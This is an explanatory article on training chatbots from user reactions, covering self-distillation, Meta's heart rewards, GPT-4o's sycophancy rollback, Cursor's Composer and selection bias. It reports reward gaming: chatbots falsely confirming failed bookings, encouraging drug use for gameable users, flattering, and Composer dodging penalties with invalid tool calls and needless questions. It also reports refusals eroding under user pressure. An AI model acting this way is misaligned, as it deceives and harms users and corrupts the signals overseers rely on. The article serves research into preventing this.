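1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. A program adds the reply to the original prompt as a "future user message" and tells the model to use it as a guide.
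3. The program feeds the old answer back in and records how likely the model now finds each token (a word or part of a word).
4. It compares these probabilities with the ones the model gave before it saw the reply.
5. Training makes the tokens that gained probability more likely in response to the original request, and those that lost probability less likely.

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token of its answer before it saw the user's reply, and *qᵢ* the probability that it gives to the same token afterwards. Both take the earlier tokens of the answer as given. The learning signal for the token is the log-ratio

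$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

In the water example, suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, which falls to 0.05 when "I said YES or NO only" is added to its context. The signal is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so training strongly discourages the comma. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.8 to 0.88, its signal is about +0.1, so training slightly reinforces it, whereas a "bad" label would have discouraged both "YES" and the comma.

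In a real example from the paper, a user asked for a more formal version of an email, and informal words such as "Hey" and "Just" received large negative values. On average, these updates move the model's prediction at each point towards the prediction it makes with hindsight.

### When the signal matches what users want

The program never learns what the user wanted, so it isn't obvious that the updates serve the user. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a theoretical argument based on two assumptions, which they describe as idealised. Write *x* for the conversation up to the answer, *y* for the answer, *o* for the user's next message and *π* for the model's probability of giving an answer. The first assumption is that the user is more likely to send a message the more reward *r* it brings:

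$$p(o\mid x,y)\propto p(o\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y,o)\big)$$

The second is that the model takes account of the message exactly as Bayes' rule requires:

$$\pi(y\mid x,o)\propto p(o\mid x,y)\,\pi(y\mid x)$$

Together they imply that the log-ratio for a whole answer, averaged over the messages the user might send, is

$$E_o\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,o)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]=r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

Here *r(x, y)* is the user's average reward from the answer, and *Z* makes the probabilities of all possible messages add up to one. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward.

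However, *Z* also depends on the answer, so the method maximises the user's reward only if *Z* is about the same for every answer. Suppose a chatbot could give an accountant either a correct tax figure or a wrong one. The correct figure is worth five points more to her, but she can't tell them apart and would reply the same way to either. The five points then appear in both *r* and log *Z* and cancel out, so the signal favours neither answer. In practice, the method can learn only about faults that affect what users write next.

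The second assumption can fail too. A model that takes "Great job" literally after it has deleted someone's file will reinforce the deletion.

### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. These conversations contained roughly 50,000 answers that were followed by a user message. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the hard prompts cover mathematics and coding.

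| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

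Qwen3-8B improved on every test, while Qwen3-4B gained most on AlpacaEval 2 but got worse on hard prompts. The researchers suggest that the method works best with models that can reliably interpret a user's reply. Many of the changes are small, though. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.1 points amounts to about six more correct answers. The researchers also don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

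Conversations rich in feedback helped. When the researchers used 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 84.5 on IFEval, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

Training Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's old answers halved its AlpacaEval 2 score to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't report a stricter test, which would be to rescore each answer using a message from an unrelated conversation. If a model improved as much with the wrong messages, the content of the feedback would explain little of the gains.

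In one example of a change of subject, the user asked for an email to a teammate and then wrote, "What is 27*4?" The signal was close to zero throughout the email, so training would hardly have changed the model. Most follow-up messages are neutral, so it helps developers that the method needs no detector to remove them. However, the evidence is a small set of illustrative examples. Some tokens also received slightly positive values after a change of subject, so if a job applicant gave up on her cover letter and asked for a recipe, training might slightly reinforce the letter.

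### What makes a correction useful

Some corrections identify a fault much more precisely than others. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares two kinds of correction for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learning to solve mathematics problems. The model rescored its solution after receiving either a complete correct solution or a critique that followed the model's own steps, copying the correct ones and fixing the rest.

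After training with the critique, the model solved 35.8% of test problems on average, compared with 30.6% after training with the complete solution and 19.7% after training on right-or-wrong rewards alone. These figures are probably too high, because there were only 30 test problems and Kara and Ersoy picked each method's best result on them from several points in training. Their analysis of individual tokens is more informative. The complete solution made the model less confident in almost every token of its own answer, even when that answer was right, because the solution used different wording and notation. With the critique, the drop in confidence was concentrated around the error.

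By analogy, a tenant who pastes in her own rewrite of the model's letter may teach the model less than one who writes "friendlier, please", because training on her version would penalize every phrase she happened to word differently. No one has tested this with real users' corrections.

Corrections are also less common than reactions in general, so a method that uses only corrections may learn slowly. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three simulated users who shared one model: a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. After each user reply, a judge model scored the previous answer as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contained a usable correction, the judge also turned it into a short hint, and the model rescored its answer using the hint.

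| Training signal | Average sessions needed to learn the preferences |
|---|---|
| Hints only | 29.7 |
| Polarity only | 14.1 |
| Both | 10.3 |

Learning from content alone took twice as long as learning from polarity alone, but adding content to polarity saved about four sessions. According to the paper, hints carry more information but are available for fewer answers. The preferences were very simple (the teaching assistant just wanted at least 100 tokens), so the relative value of content and polarity could differ for subtler preferences.

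They also found a few tokens can dominate the training. If a token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.0001, its signal is −8.7, over three times that of the comma in the water example. The researchers therefore limited each log-ratio to between −1 and 1 in this experiment. In a separate test with a looser limit, about a fifth of responses eventually ran past the maximum length, compared with half without a limit on the log-ratio.

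### Adapting to one person

One user's complaint about length may not apply to another. The Meta researchers looked at the personas of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred expansive ones. A model that learns from both groups without distinguishing them will disappoint many people, so some researchers have tried adapting the model to each user.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who wanted short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. A judge playing that user preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original over 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and over 95% of the time after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. In another experiment, a Qwen3-8B model learned three compatible preferences in turn, including a dislike of emojis and of filler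 praise, without losing the earlier ones.

The simulated users were told to comment only on whether an answer matched their preferences, and the same language model played both the user and the judge. Real users are much less forthcoming. Peng and colleagues found complaints in 17% of follow-up messages in WildChat. At that rate, it would take about 300 follow-up messages to collect 50 complaints.

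A chatbot can also adapt without any change to the model. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores preferences as notes, such as "show each step when solving algebra", and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. The user's next message helps the system learn which notes to retrieve. Words like "incorrect" and "redo" count against the last selection, while "thanks" and "continue" count in its favour. In tests with simulated users, the system reduced user effort and unfinished sessions, but the users completed about as many tasks as with a strong rival method.

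Notes may be the better choice for a single user. In the *OpenClaw-RL* experiments, retraining a separate model for each person took 15.0 sessions on average, and two memory systems each took 15.1. Retraining was faster only when the three users shared a model. Each of those users had a different task and a different preference. If two users had wanted opposite styles for the same task, the shared model would also have needed input identifying the user.

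### Silence and pressure

None of these methods can learn from an answer that the user doesn't reply to. WildChat conversations average 2.5 exchanges, so about 40% of the answers are the last in their conversation. Self-distillation uses none of these, including the letter that finally satisfied the tenant and the answer that made another user give up. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out about 6,000 of the 20,000 WildFeedback conversations because they contained only one exchange.

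RLHI has a second method for requests that the user never followed up. Llama generates 64 answers, and a reward model given the user's persona selects the best and worst for DPO. In comparisons judged from the user's perspective, the resulting model won 51.3%, against 47.9% when the reward model had no persona. Developers can use this method if the same user has revealed some preferences elsewhere, but it doesn't use the user's departure as feedback.

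A user who presses for a harmful answer poses a more serious problem. Suppose the man who wants a fake bank message replies to the model's refusal, "It's for a fraud awareness course, so please write it." With this reply in its context, the model might lower the probability of "I can't" at the start of its refusal from 0.9 to 0.3, a signal of −1.1. Training would then make the refusal less likely in response to his original request, which didn't mention a course. The formula doesn't account for whether the refusal was justified.

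Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in this way, but they don't test it. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closest to a test. It gave Qwen3 14B harmful requests and repeatedly trained it by self-distillation on the replies of simulated users. The model's behaviour got progressively worse on two safety benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, even though these users didn't press for harmful answers and praised its initial refusals. The effect of users deliberately pushing for unsafe behaviour remains unmeasured.

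Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt used when the model rescores an answer, so that it can discount a harmful demand. RLHI's filter offers some protection by discarding rewrites that score below the original answer. But this works only if the reward model scores a justified refusal above a harmful answer, which WildReward usually didn't do without its refusal check.

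## What models learn when the user's reaction is the target

The man who argues for his fake bank message is trying to change what the model does. Most users are not, but a chatbot trained on their reactions can still learn bad habits. In old logs, answers that drew no complaint were good more often than answers that drew one. But once a developer rewards the absence of complaints, anything that prevents a complaint counts as a success, including a convincing lie. Feedback gaming is a model's learned habit of producing the favourable cue without serving the user better.

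A developer can easily mistake hidden failures for progress. In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000 answers fail, and users complain about 30% of failures and 1% of good answers, which makes 68 complaints. If training leads the model to cover up half of its failures, and users complain about only 1% of the hidden ones, complaints fall to 39. The total would be the same if the model had really halved its failures, so the developer can't tell from the complaint count which of the two happened.

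Each cue encourages the model to game it in a different way. A chatbot can avoid complaints through what researchers call sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia or praising a business plan with an impossible sales forecast.

If the reward depends on users staying, the model can earn it by flattering them, leaving out the last step of an answer so that they have to ask for it, or provoking them, as BlenderBot's controversial replies did. If the reward depends on users not arguing with refusals, the easiest way to earn it is to stop refusing, because a fraudster who gets the bank message he asked for has no refusal to argue with.

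### How a small bias grows

Reward models pass these biases on to the chatbot. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a reward model learns from its data that agreement is linked to approval, and the chatbot then amplifies that link in training. The survey adds that larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at working out what the user believes.

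The amplification follows from the usual training objective, whose ideal solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\lambda\, r(x,y)\big)$$

Here *π_base* is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to request *x*, *r* is the reward, and *λ* is the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model. Suppose a chatbot agrees with the user about Sydney 20% of the time and otherwise corrects him, and the reward model scores agreement half a point higher. After training, the chatbot agrees 29% of the time with *λ* = 1, 65% with *λ* = 4 and 93% with *λ* = 8.

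Picking the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the number of candidates as another measure of pressure. If agreement always scores higher, choosing the best of four answers in the Sydney example would produce agreement 59% of the time, and choosing the best of 20 would raise that to 99%.

### Simulated users who could be manipulated

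In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round, they collected conversations and used KTO to train the chatbot on the best-rated ones as good examples and the worst-rated ones as bad examples. The updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations.

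| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Help with bookings | Good news about a booking | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who took the risk and enjoyed it | To play down the danger |
| Questions about politics | Agreement | To endorse the user's view, however extreme |

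In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose wondered about taking a little heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea. In another, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that protected the new organ. Before this training, the chatbot had almost always behaved well, except for some bad advice on risky choices. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the method could only reinforce answers the chatbot happened to produce.

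The booking setting most resembles the invented example of covered-up failures. The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the table was booked, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking. Users needn't be unusually gullible for this to happen, because anyone who believes they have a table is likely to be pleased until they reach the restaurant.

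It's less plausible that every user would reward bad advice about personal problems, so the researchers repeated the experiment on those conversations with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win a good rating from them. The chatbot, which also received notes about each user's personality, learned to give harmful answers to the gameable users while treating the others normally. In one test, two users called Mateo, one independent and one gullible, sent the same message about losing their temper with their staff and their wife. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to help him explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his wife should be more submissive.

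Such targeting is hard to detect from averages, because the overall rate of harm would rise by only two percentage points even if the chatbot harmed every gameable user. Removing the personality notes might not prevent it. In follow-up tests where half of the users were gameable, the chatbot could also identify them from small differences in their first messages or from their replies to its first answer, though sometimes less reliably.

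The trained models also wrote out private reasoning before answering. Some of it looked like deliberate manipulation, but more often the models justified whatever training had rewarded. A developer who searched this reasoning for a plan to deceive would therefore miss many harmful answers.

The experiment doesn't show how common such users are, because the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less if 2% of users is enough to produce the behavior. They also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found similar effects when real people judged answers in lower-stakes tasks. The simulated ratings were explicit feedback, representing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but a chatbot that can earn a thumbs-up by falsely claiming to have made a booking can avoid a complaint in the same way.

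### Hearts for Meta AI

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, its researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a message a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the model's dataset of a million examples.

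They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama3-70B. All three used a reward for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (0.3), both learned from paid annotators' judgements. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Each then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
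| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With a baseline of one heart per thousand messages, the gains amount to about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. According to the paper's summary, the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

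The aggressive version learned to say goodbye with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes repeated its farewell on every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often used a heart to end a conversation warmly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

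Goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. If they still earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the other 26 points presumably came from tone, since the trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may be a real improvement. The reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, so users who wanted accurate advice would have gained little from this training.

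The reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts, and training on it did increase hearts. The weak point was the assumption that more hearts meant better answers, and a more accurate predictor wouldn't fix that.

The researchers call hearts implicit feedback. A heart is technically explicit, because the user has to hold down a message and choose a reaction. But users aren't asked to rate the answer, and a heart may mean affection, thanks or goodbye, so a developer has to interpret it as cautiously as any implicit cue.

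### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious failure when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

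OpenAI's offline tests of the new version generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen users, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

Return visits also counted in the update's favour. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Despite the objection,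 OpenAI released HH, a flawed model that both an explicit and an implicit signal had favoured.

The new reward was probably not the only cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the company went back to a version from March.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an opt-in early testing phase for users. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

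A longer-term measure helps only if people come back for good reasons. HH did well on daily return visits, but some people may have come back for flattery. OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company looks at return visits because they show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This makes frequent use a poor measure of benefit, though it doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use a chatbot more.

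The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Learning from programmers every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains much more directly on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company converts users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards, retrains the model, tests it and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. Because releases are so frequent, the model learns mostly from reactions to its own recent behaviour.

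In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards by making invalid tool calls, such as malformed requests to read a file. Cursor had been discarding any example that contained one, so the model learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures were never penalized. Cursor fixed this by treating the invalid calls as bad examples. This kind of gaming exploits the rules for discarding examples, so it would work even if every user reacted sensibly.

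The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is sometimes the right response to a vague request, but this reward encouraged Composer to ask even when it wasn't. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

A hypothetical example shows why it needed to watch that rate. Suppose a model makes 50 easy edits and 50 risky ones. Users keep 80% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones, or 60% overall. If the model replaces half of the risky edits with questions, users keep 50 of the remaining 75 edits, or 67%. The model looks more reliable, although it's no better at coding and now does less of the work.

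Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to game its reward unnoticed, because people with work to do notice when the model stops helping, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. This is plausible when the model fails to make an edit, but much less so when it falsely confirms a booking or gives the user flattery they enjoy.

### Good ratings for harmful conversations

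Anthropic has evidence that users sometimes reward responses that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential. The patterns they found included Claude confirming users' beliefs that others were conspiring against them and writing romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

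Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. A language model classified the conversations, and over 95% of its labels on a test set were within one severity level of a human's label.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three types. Ratings were also above average when users had evidently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had made judgements or taken actions at odds with their own values, probably because many already regretted it. One group of users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then complained that "it wasn't me".

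Ratings therefore do reflect regret, but only if the user notices the harm and returns to the same conversation. Someone who still believes in the conspiracy will leave a good rating, and would probably also write no complaint and come back the next day. Combining ratings, complaints and return visits would not help a developer find the problem.

These ratings don't prove that users preferred the harmful answers. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

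### Which defences have been tested?

The simplest defence is to use cues only for diagnosis, not for training. Meta's reward model could work well for this, since it predicted changes in hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. But a developer who uses cues to choose between versions is still optimising for the cue, as with HH. Choosing among a few versions optimises for it much less strongly than training on thousands of examples, but the versions may already differ in how much they flatter.

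Several measures together are harder to misread than one. Meta's aggressive version looked 28% better when judged by hearts alone, but the extra goodbyes and missing follow-up questions partly explained the hearts. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts several behaviours over several time periods. A developer could then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalise it.

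Researchers have tested filters more thoroughly, with mixed results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried training the chatbot on the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage the user from booking instead. For example, when the booking tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the chatbot dwelt on how tiring subtitles can be.

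That answer looks harmless, so a judge reading the conversation has little reason to remove it. In the political and personal conversations, the judge recognised most of the harmful answers, but the chatbot still learned to give them from borderline cases that passed the filter. Meta's filter for reactions against safe answers also helped only slightly. By contrast, the refusal check in WildReward greatly changed the reward model's preferences. It targeted one known mistake that a judge could recognise from the text, but Peng and colleagues didn't test whether a chatbot could evade it.

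Adding safety examples was less effective than filtering. Williams and colleagues mixed in two standard safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, but the harmful behaviour remained. The added data also improved the chatbot's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made a harmful model look safer.

Meta's experiment is the best test of balancing several rewards. Giving hearts a low weight avoided the repeated farewells but reduced helpfulness by 4%, and the share of messages containing "bye" still nearly tripled. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

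Another team at Meta gave user reactions a smaller role. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) developed chatbots for entertainment and companionship on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because they found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. They tried five user signals and kept two, whether the user continued and whether they gave a thumbs-up, which they used to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions they released increased engagement, which was the goal, but this doesn't show that users were better off.

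Annotators' preferences don't remove the problem either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and picked the answers that a preference model scored highest. The preference model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but using it to pick answers didn't much change how often they were disempowering. On these artificial prompts, this method avoided the bias in the raw ratings but didn't correct the chatbot's existing behaviour.

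The last defence is to test a model on something other than the cue it was trained on. General benchmarks aren't enough. Williams and colleagues' harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the scores showed no difference. OpenAI's offline tests also missed sycophancy. Cursor did better by monitoring how often its model edited code, which revealed the specific way the model was avoiding work.

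Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting answers to the kinds of requests used in training, because the learned behaviour appears there. The check should also use evidence that the model's words can't influence. For a booking assistant, a program could compare every confirmation with the restaurant's records and count how often the assistant talked people out of booking after the booking tool failed.

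## Which users the cues come from

Even a chatbot that never games its cues learns only from the people who give them. In an earlier example, an accountant objected to a wrong tax rule that a hundred other people had accepted, so her complaint helps them too. But if those people dislike jargon that doesn't bother her, the developer may never find out. This distortion, called selection bias, arises because some answers or users are more likely than others to produce a recorded cue.

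Adding users doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Peng and colleagues got better reward models from data with a larger number of distinct users, but the bias remains if the new users resemble the existing ones. For example, if most users are accountants, adding more accountants would still produce complaints mainly about tax.

### Five complaints to one

Suppose 500 fluent English speakers and 500 learners of English each ask a chatbot one question. (The numbers are invented.) In each group, 100 answers fail. The fluent speakers object to padding, while the learners can't follow the idioms. The fluent speakers complain about half of their failed answers, and the learners about a tenth.

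| | Fluent speakers | Learners |
|---|---|---|
| Failed answers | 100 | 100 |
| Complaints | 50 | 10 |
| Share of all complaints | 83% | 17% |
| Weight needed for each complaint | 2 | 10 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 100 |

A developer who trains on these 60 complaints treats padding as five times as important as idioms, although each fault spoils the same number of answers. Training could then look successful without reducing failures. Suppose it halved the failures due to padding but removed so many explanations that another 50 learners got answers they couldn't follow. There would still be 200 failures, but complaints would fall from 60 to 40.

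Survey statisticians correct for this kind of imbalance by giving more weight to people who are less likely to respond. For a complaint from group *g*, the weight is

$$w_g=\frac{1}{\hat e_g}$$

where *ê_g* is the estimated probability that someone in that group complains after a failed answer. During training, the developer multiplies the loss for each complaint by its weight, and the two faults then count equally. ImplicitRM, described earlier, also allows for unequal readiness to act, but its estimate depends on the request and the answer, not on the user.

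The probability that a dissatisfied user complains is hard to estimate, because the log shows only that fluent speakers complained after 10% of answers and learners after 2%. Learners who complained 10 times could have had 100 failures or only 20. If they had 20, the correct weight is 2, and a weight of 10 would exaggerate their dissatisfaction fivefold. To find out, the developer could ask a random sample of each group whether the answer was what they needed, then check what share of the dissatisfied users had complained.

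Large weights also magnify mistakes. If a detector wrongly finds a complaint after 1% of the 400 good answers in each group, it adds four false complaints per group. After weighting, these count as 8 for the fluent speakers and 40 for the learners, which is 29% of the learners' weighted total.

Even if complaints are weighted accurately to correct for groups that complain less often, the people who complain may not represent the rest of their group. If ten out of a hundred English learners complain about a chatbot's idioms, those ten probably have better English than the other ninety, so they may struggle with different idioms. Weighting also can't help if no learners complain, because there are no complaints to weight.

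### Who complains, swears and pushes back

Published surveys mostly measure how often people react, not how often they react after a failure. Some of the most detailed figures come from Searchable, a company that tracks how brands appear in chatbots' answers. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*, Searchable analysed more than 8 million messages that an opt-in panel of Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. A third of the users swore at or insulted a chatbot at least once. The group rates below come from CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026) and TechRadar's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*.

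The German figures come from a survey of 1,005 people by the industry association Bitkom, reported in heise online's *Men insult AI bots* and krone.at's *Insulting AI chatbots is a man's job*. The last row uses Grosse and Ebert's counts for regular chatbot users in the UK.

| Survey | What it measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable | Derogatory words per 10,000 | Men 22.0, women 16.5 |
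| Searchable | Derogatory words per 10,000 | Ages 35–44 21.7, ages 18–24 13.3 |
| Searchable | Derogatory words per 10,000 | Nevada 22.7, New Jersey 11.4 |
| Bitkom | Has insulted a chatbot | Men 9%, women 3% |
| Bitkom | Has praised a chatbot | Men 13%, women 14% |
| Grosse and Ebert | Has tried to get around a refusal | Men 32%, women 16% |

Men insulted chatbots and challenged refusals more often than women, but they may not complain more than equally dissatisfied women. They might use chatbots for harder tasks, or women might raise the same problems in plainer words. Grosse and Ebert asked about jailbreak attempts only if people remembered a refusal, so the men may just have met more refusals. The newest and the longest-standing users had also tried jailbreaking more often than the rest, but neither length of use nor gender predicted attempts in the researchers' regression.

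The Bitkom figures show how the choice of cue can make one group look more satisfied than another. Men and women were about equally likely to have praised a chatbot, but women were less likely to have insulted one. A developer who subtracted insults from praise would conclude that women were more satisfied, though they may only have been more polite about the same faults.

Surveys also give very different estimates of how common abuse is. Bitkom found that 6% of people had insulted a chatbot, while nearly 70% of the users in a survey covered by TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* admitted swearing at one. Insulting is different from swearing, and Searchable read people's messages instead of relying on their memory. Even so, the estimates are too far apart for a developer to use a complaint rate from a published survey as a weight.

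Abuse may also be more common when a task is hard or has already gone wrong several times. Searchable found that the chatbot's next answer resolved 24% of abusive complaints and 35% of plain ones, as judged by an AI model. Harder tasks could explain this gap, so it doesn't show that swearing made the answers worse. If hard tasks do draw more abuse, a developer who searches for abuse will collect too many of them.

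The same search would find some disputes over refusals. CNews reports that about 8% of the abusive messages came straight after a refusal or a lecture about safety rules. Most of these refusals involved images, often of real people, or song lyrics in a particular artist's style.

How much people swear also varies by country and first language. Linguists who analysed more than 1.7 billion words of online text from 20 English-speaking countries found the most swearing in the United States, followed by Britain and Australia, according to Monash University's *Who swears the most online*. Non-native speakers swore less, and Monash Lens' *201 ways to say ‘f\*ck’* suggests this may be because language courses rarely teach swearing. In DW's *Americans more vulgar online than Brits, Aussies*, one of the researchers says that Americans rank much lower for swearing face to face. These rankings may not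 hold for conversations with chatbots.

Word lists can widen these differences. The phrases that Scientific American quotes from Claude Code's frustration detector are all English. A list like that would miss a complaint in Spanish or a learner's polite complaint in English.

Whether users thank a chatbot also depends partly on habit. In a 2025 YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, 18% said they always used "please" or "thank you" with AI and 17% said they never did, KTVZ reports. In a US survey by Talker Research, 56% of Generation Z described themselves as polite to AI, compared with 39% of baby boomers. If someone thanks the chatbot after every answer, developers can't use the thanks to tell which answers were good.

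Rules can also change how people talk to a chatbot. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has prohibited sustained, needless cruelty towards Claude. The rule doesn't cover ordinary frustration, but some users may hold back anyway. The rate of insults could then fall without any improvement in the answers.

### Feedback meant to mislead

Some users may react in order to change the model for everyone. For example, a man who sells vitamin pills could praise every answer that recommends them and complain about every answer that doesn't. His messages would look like those of an ordinary customer.

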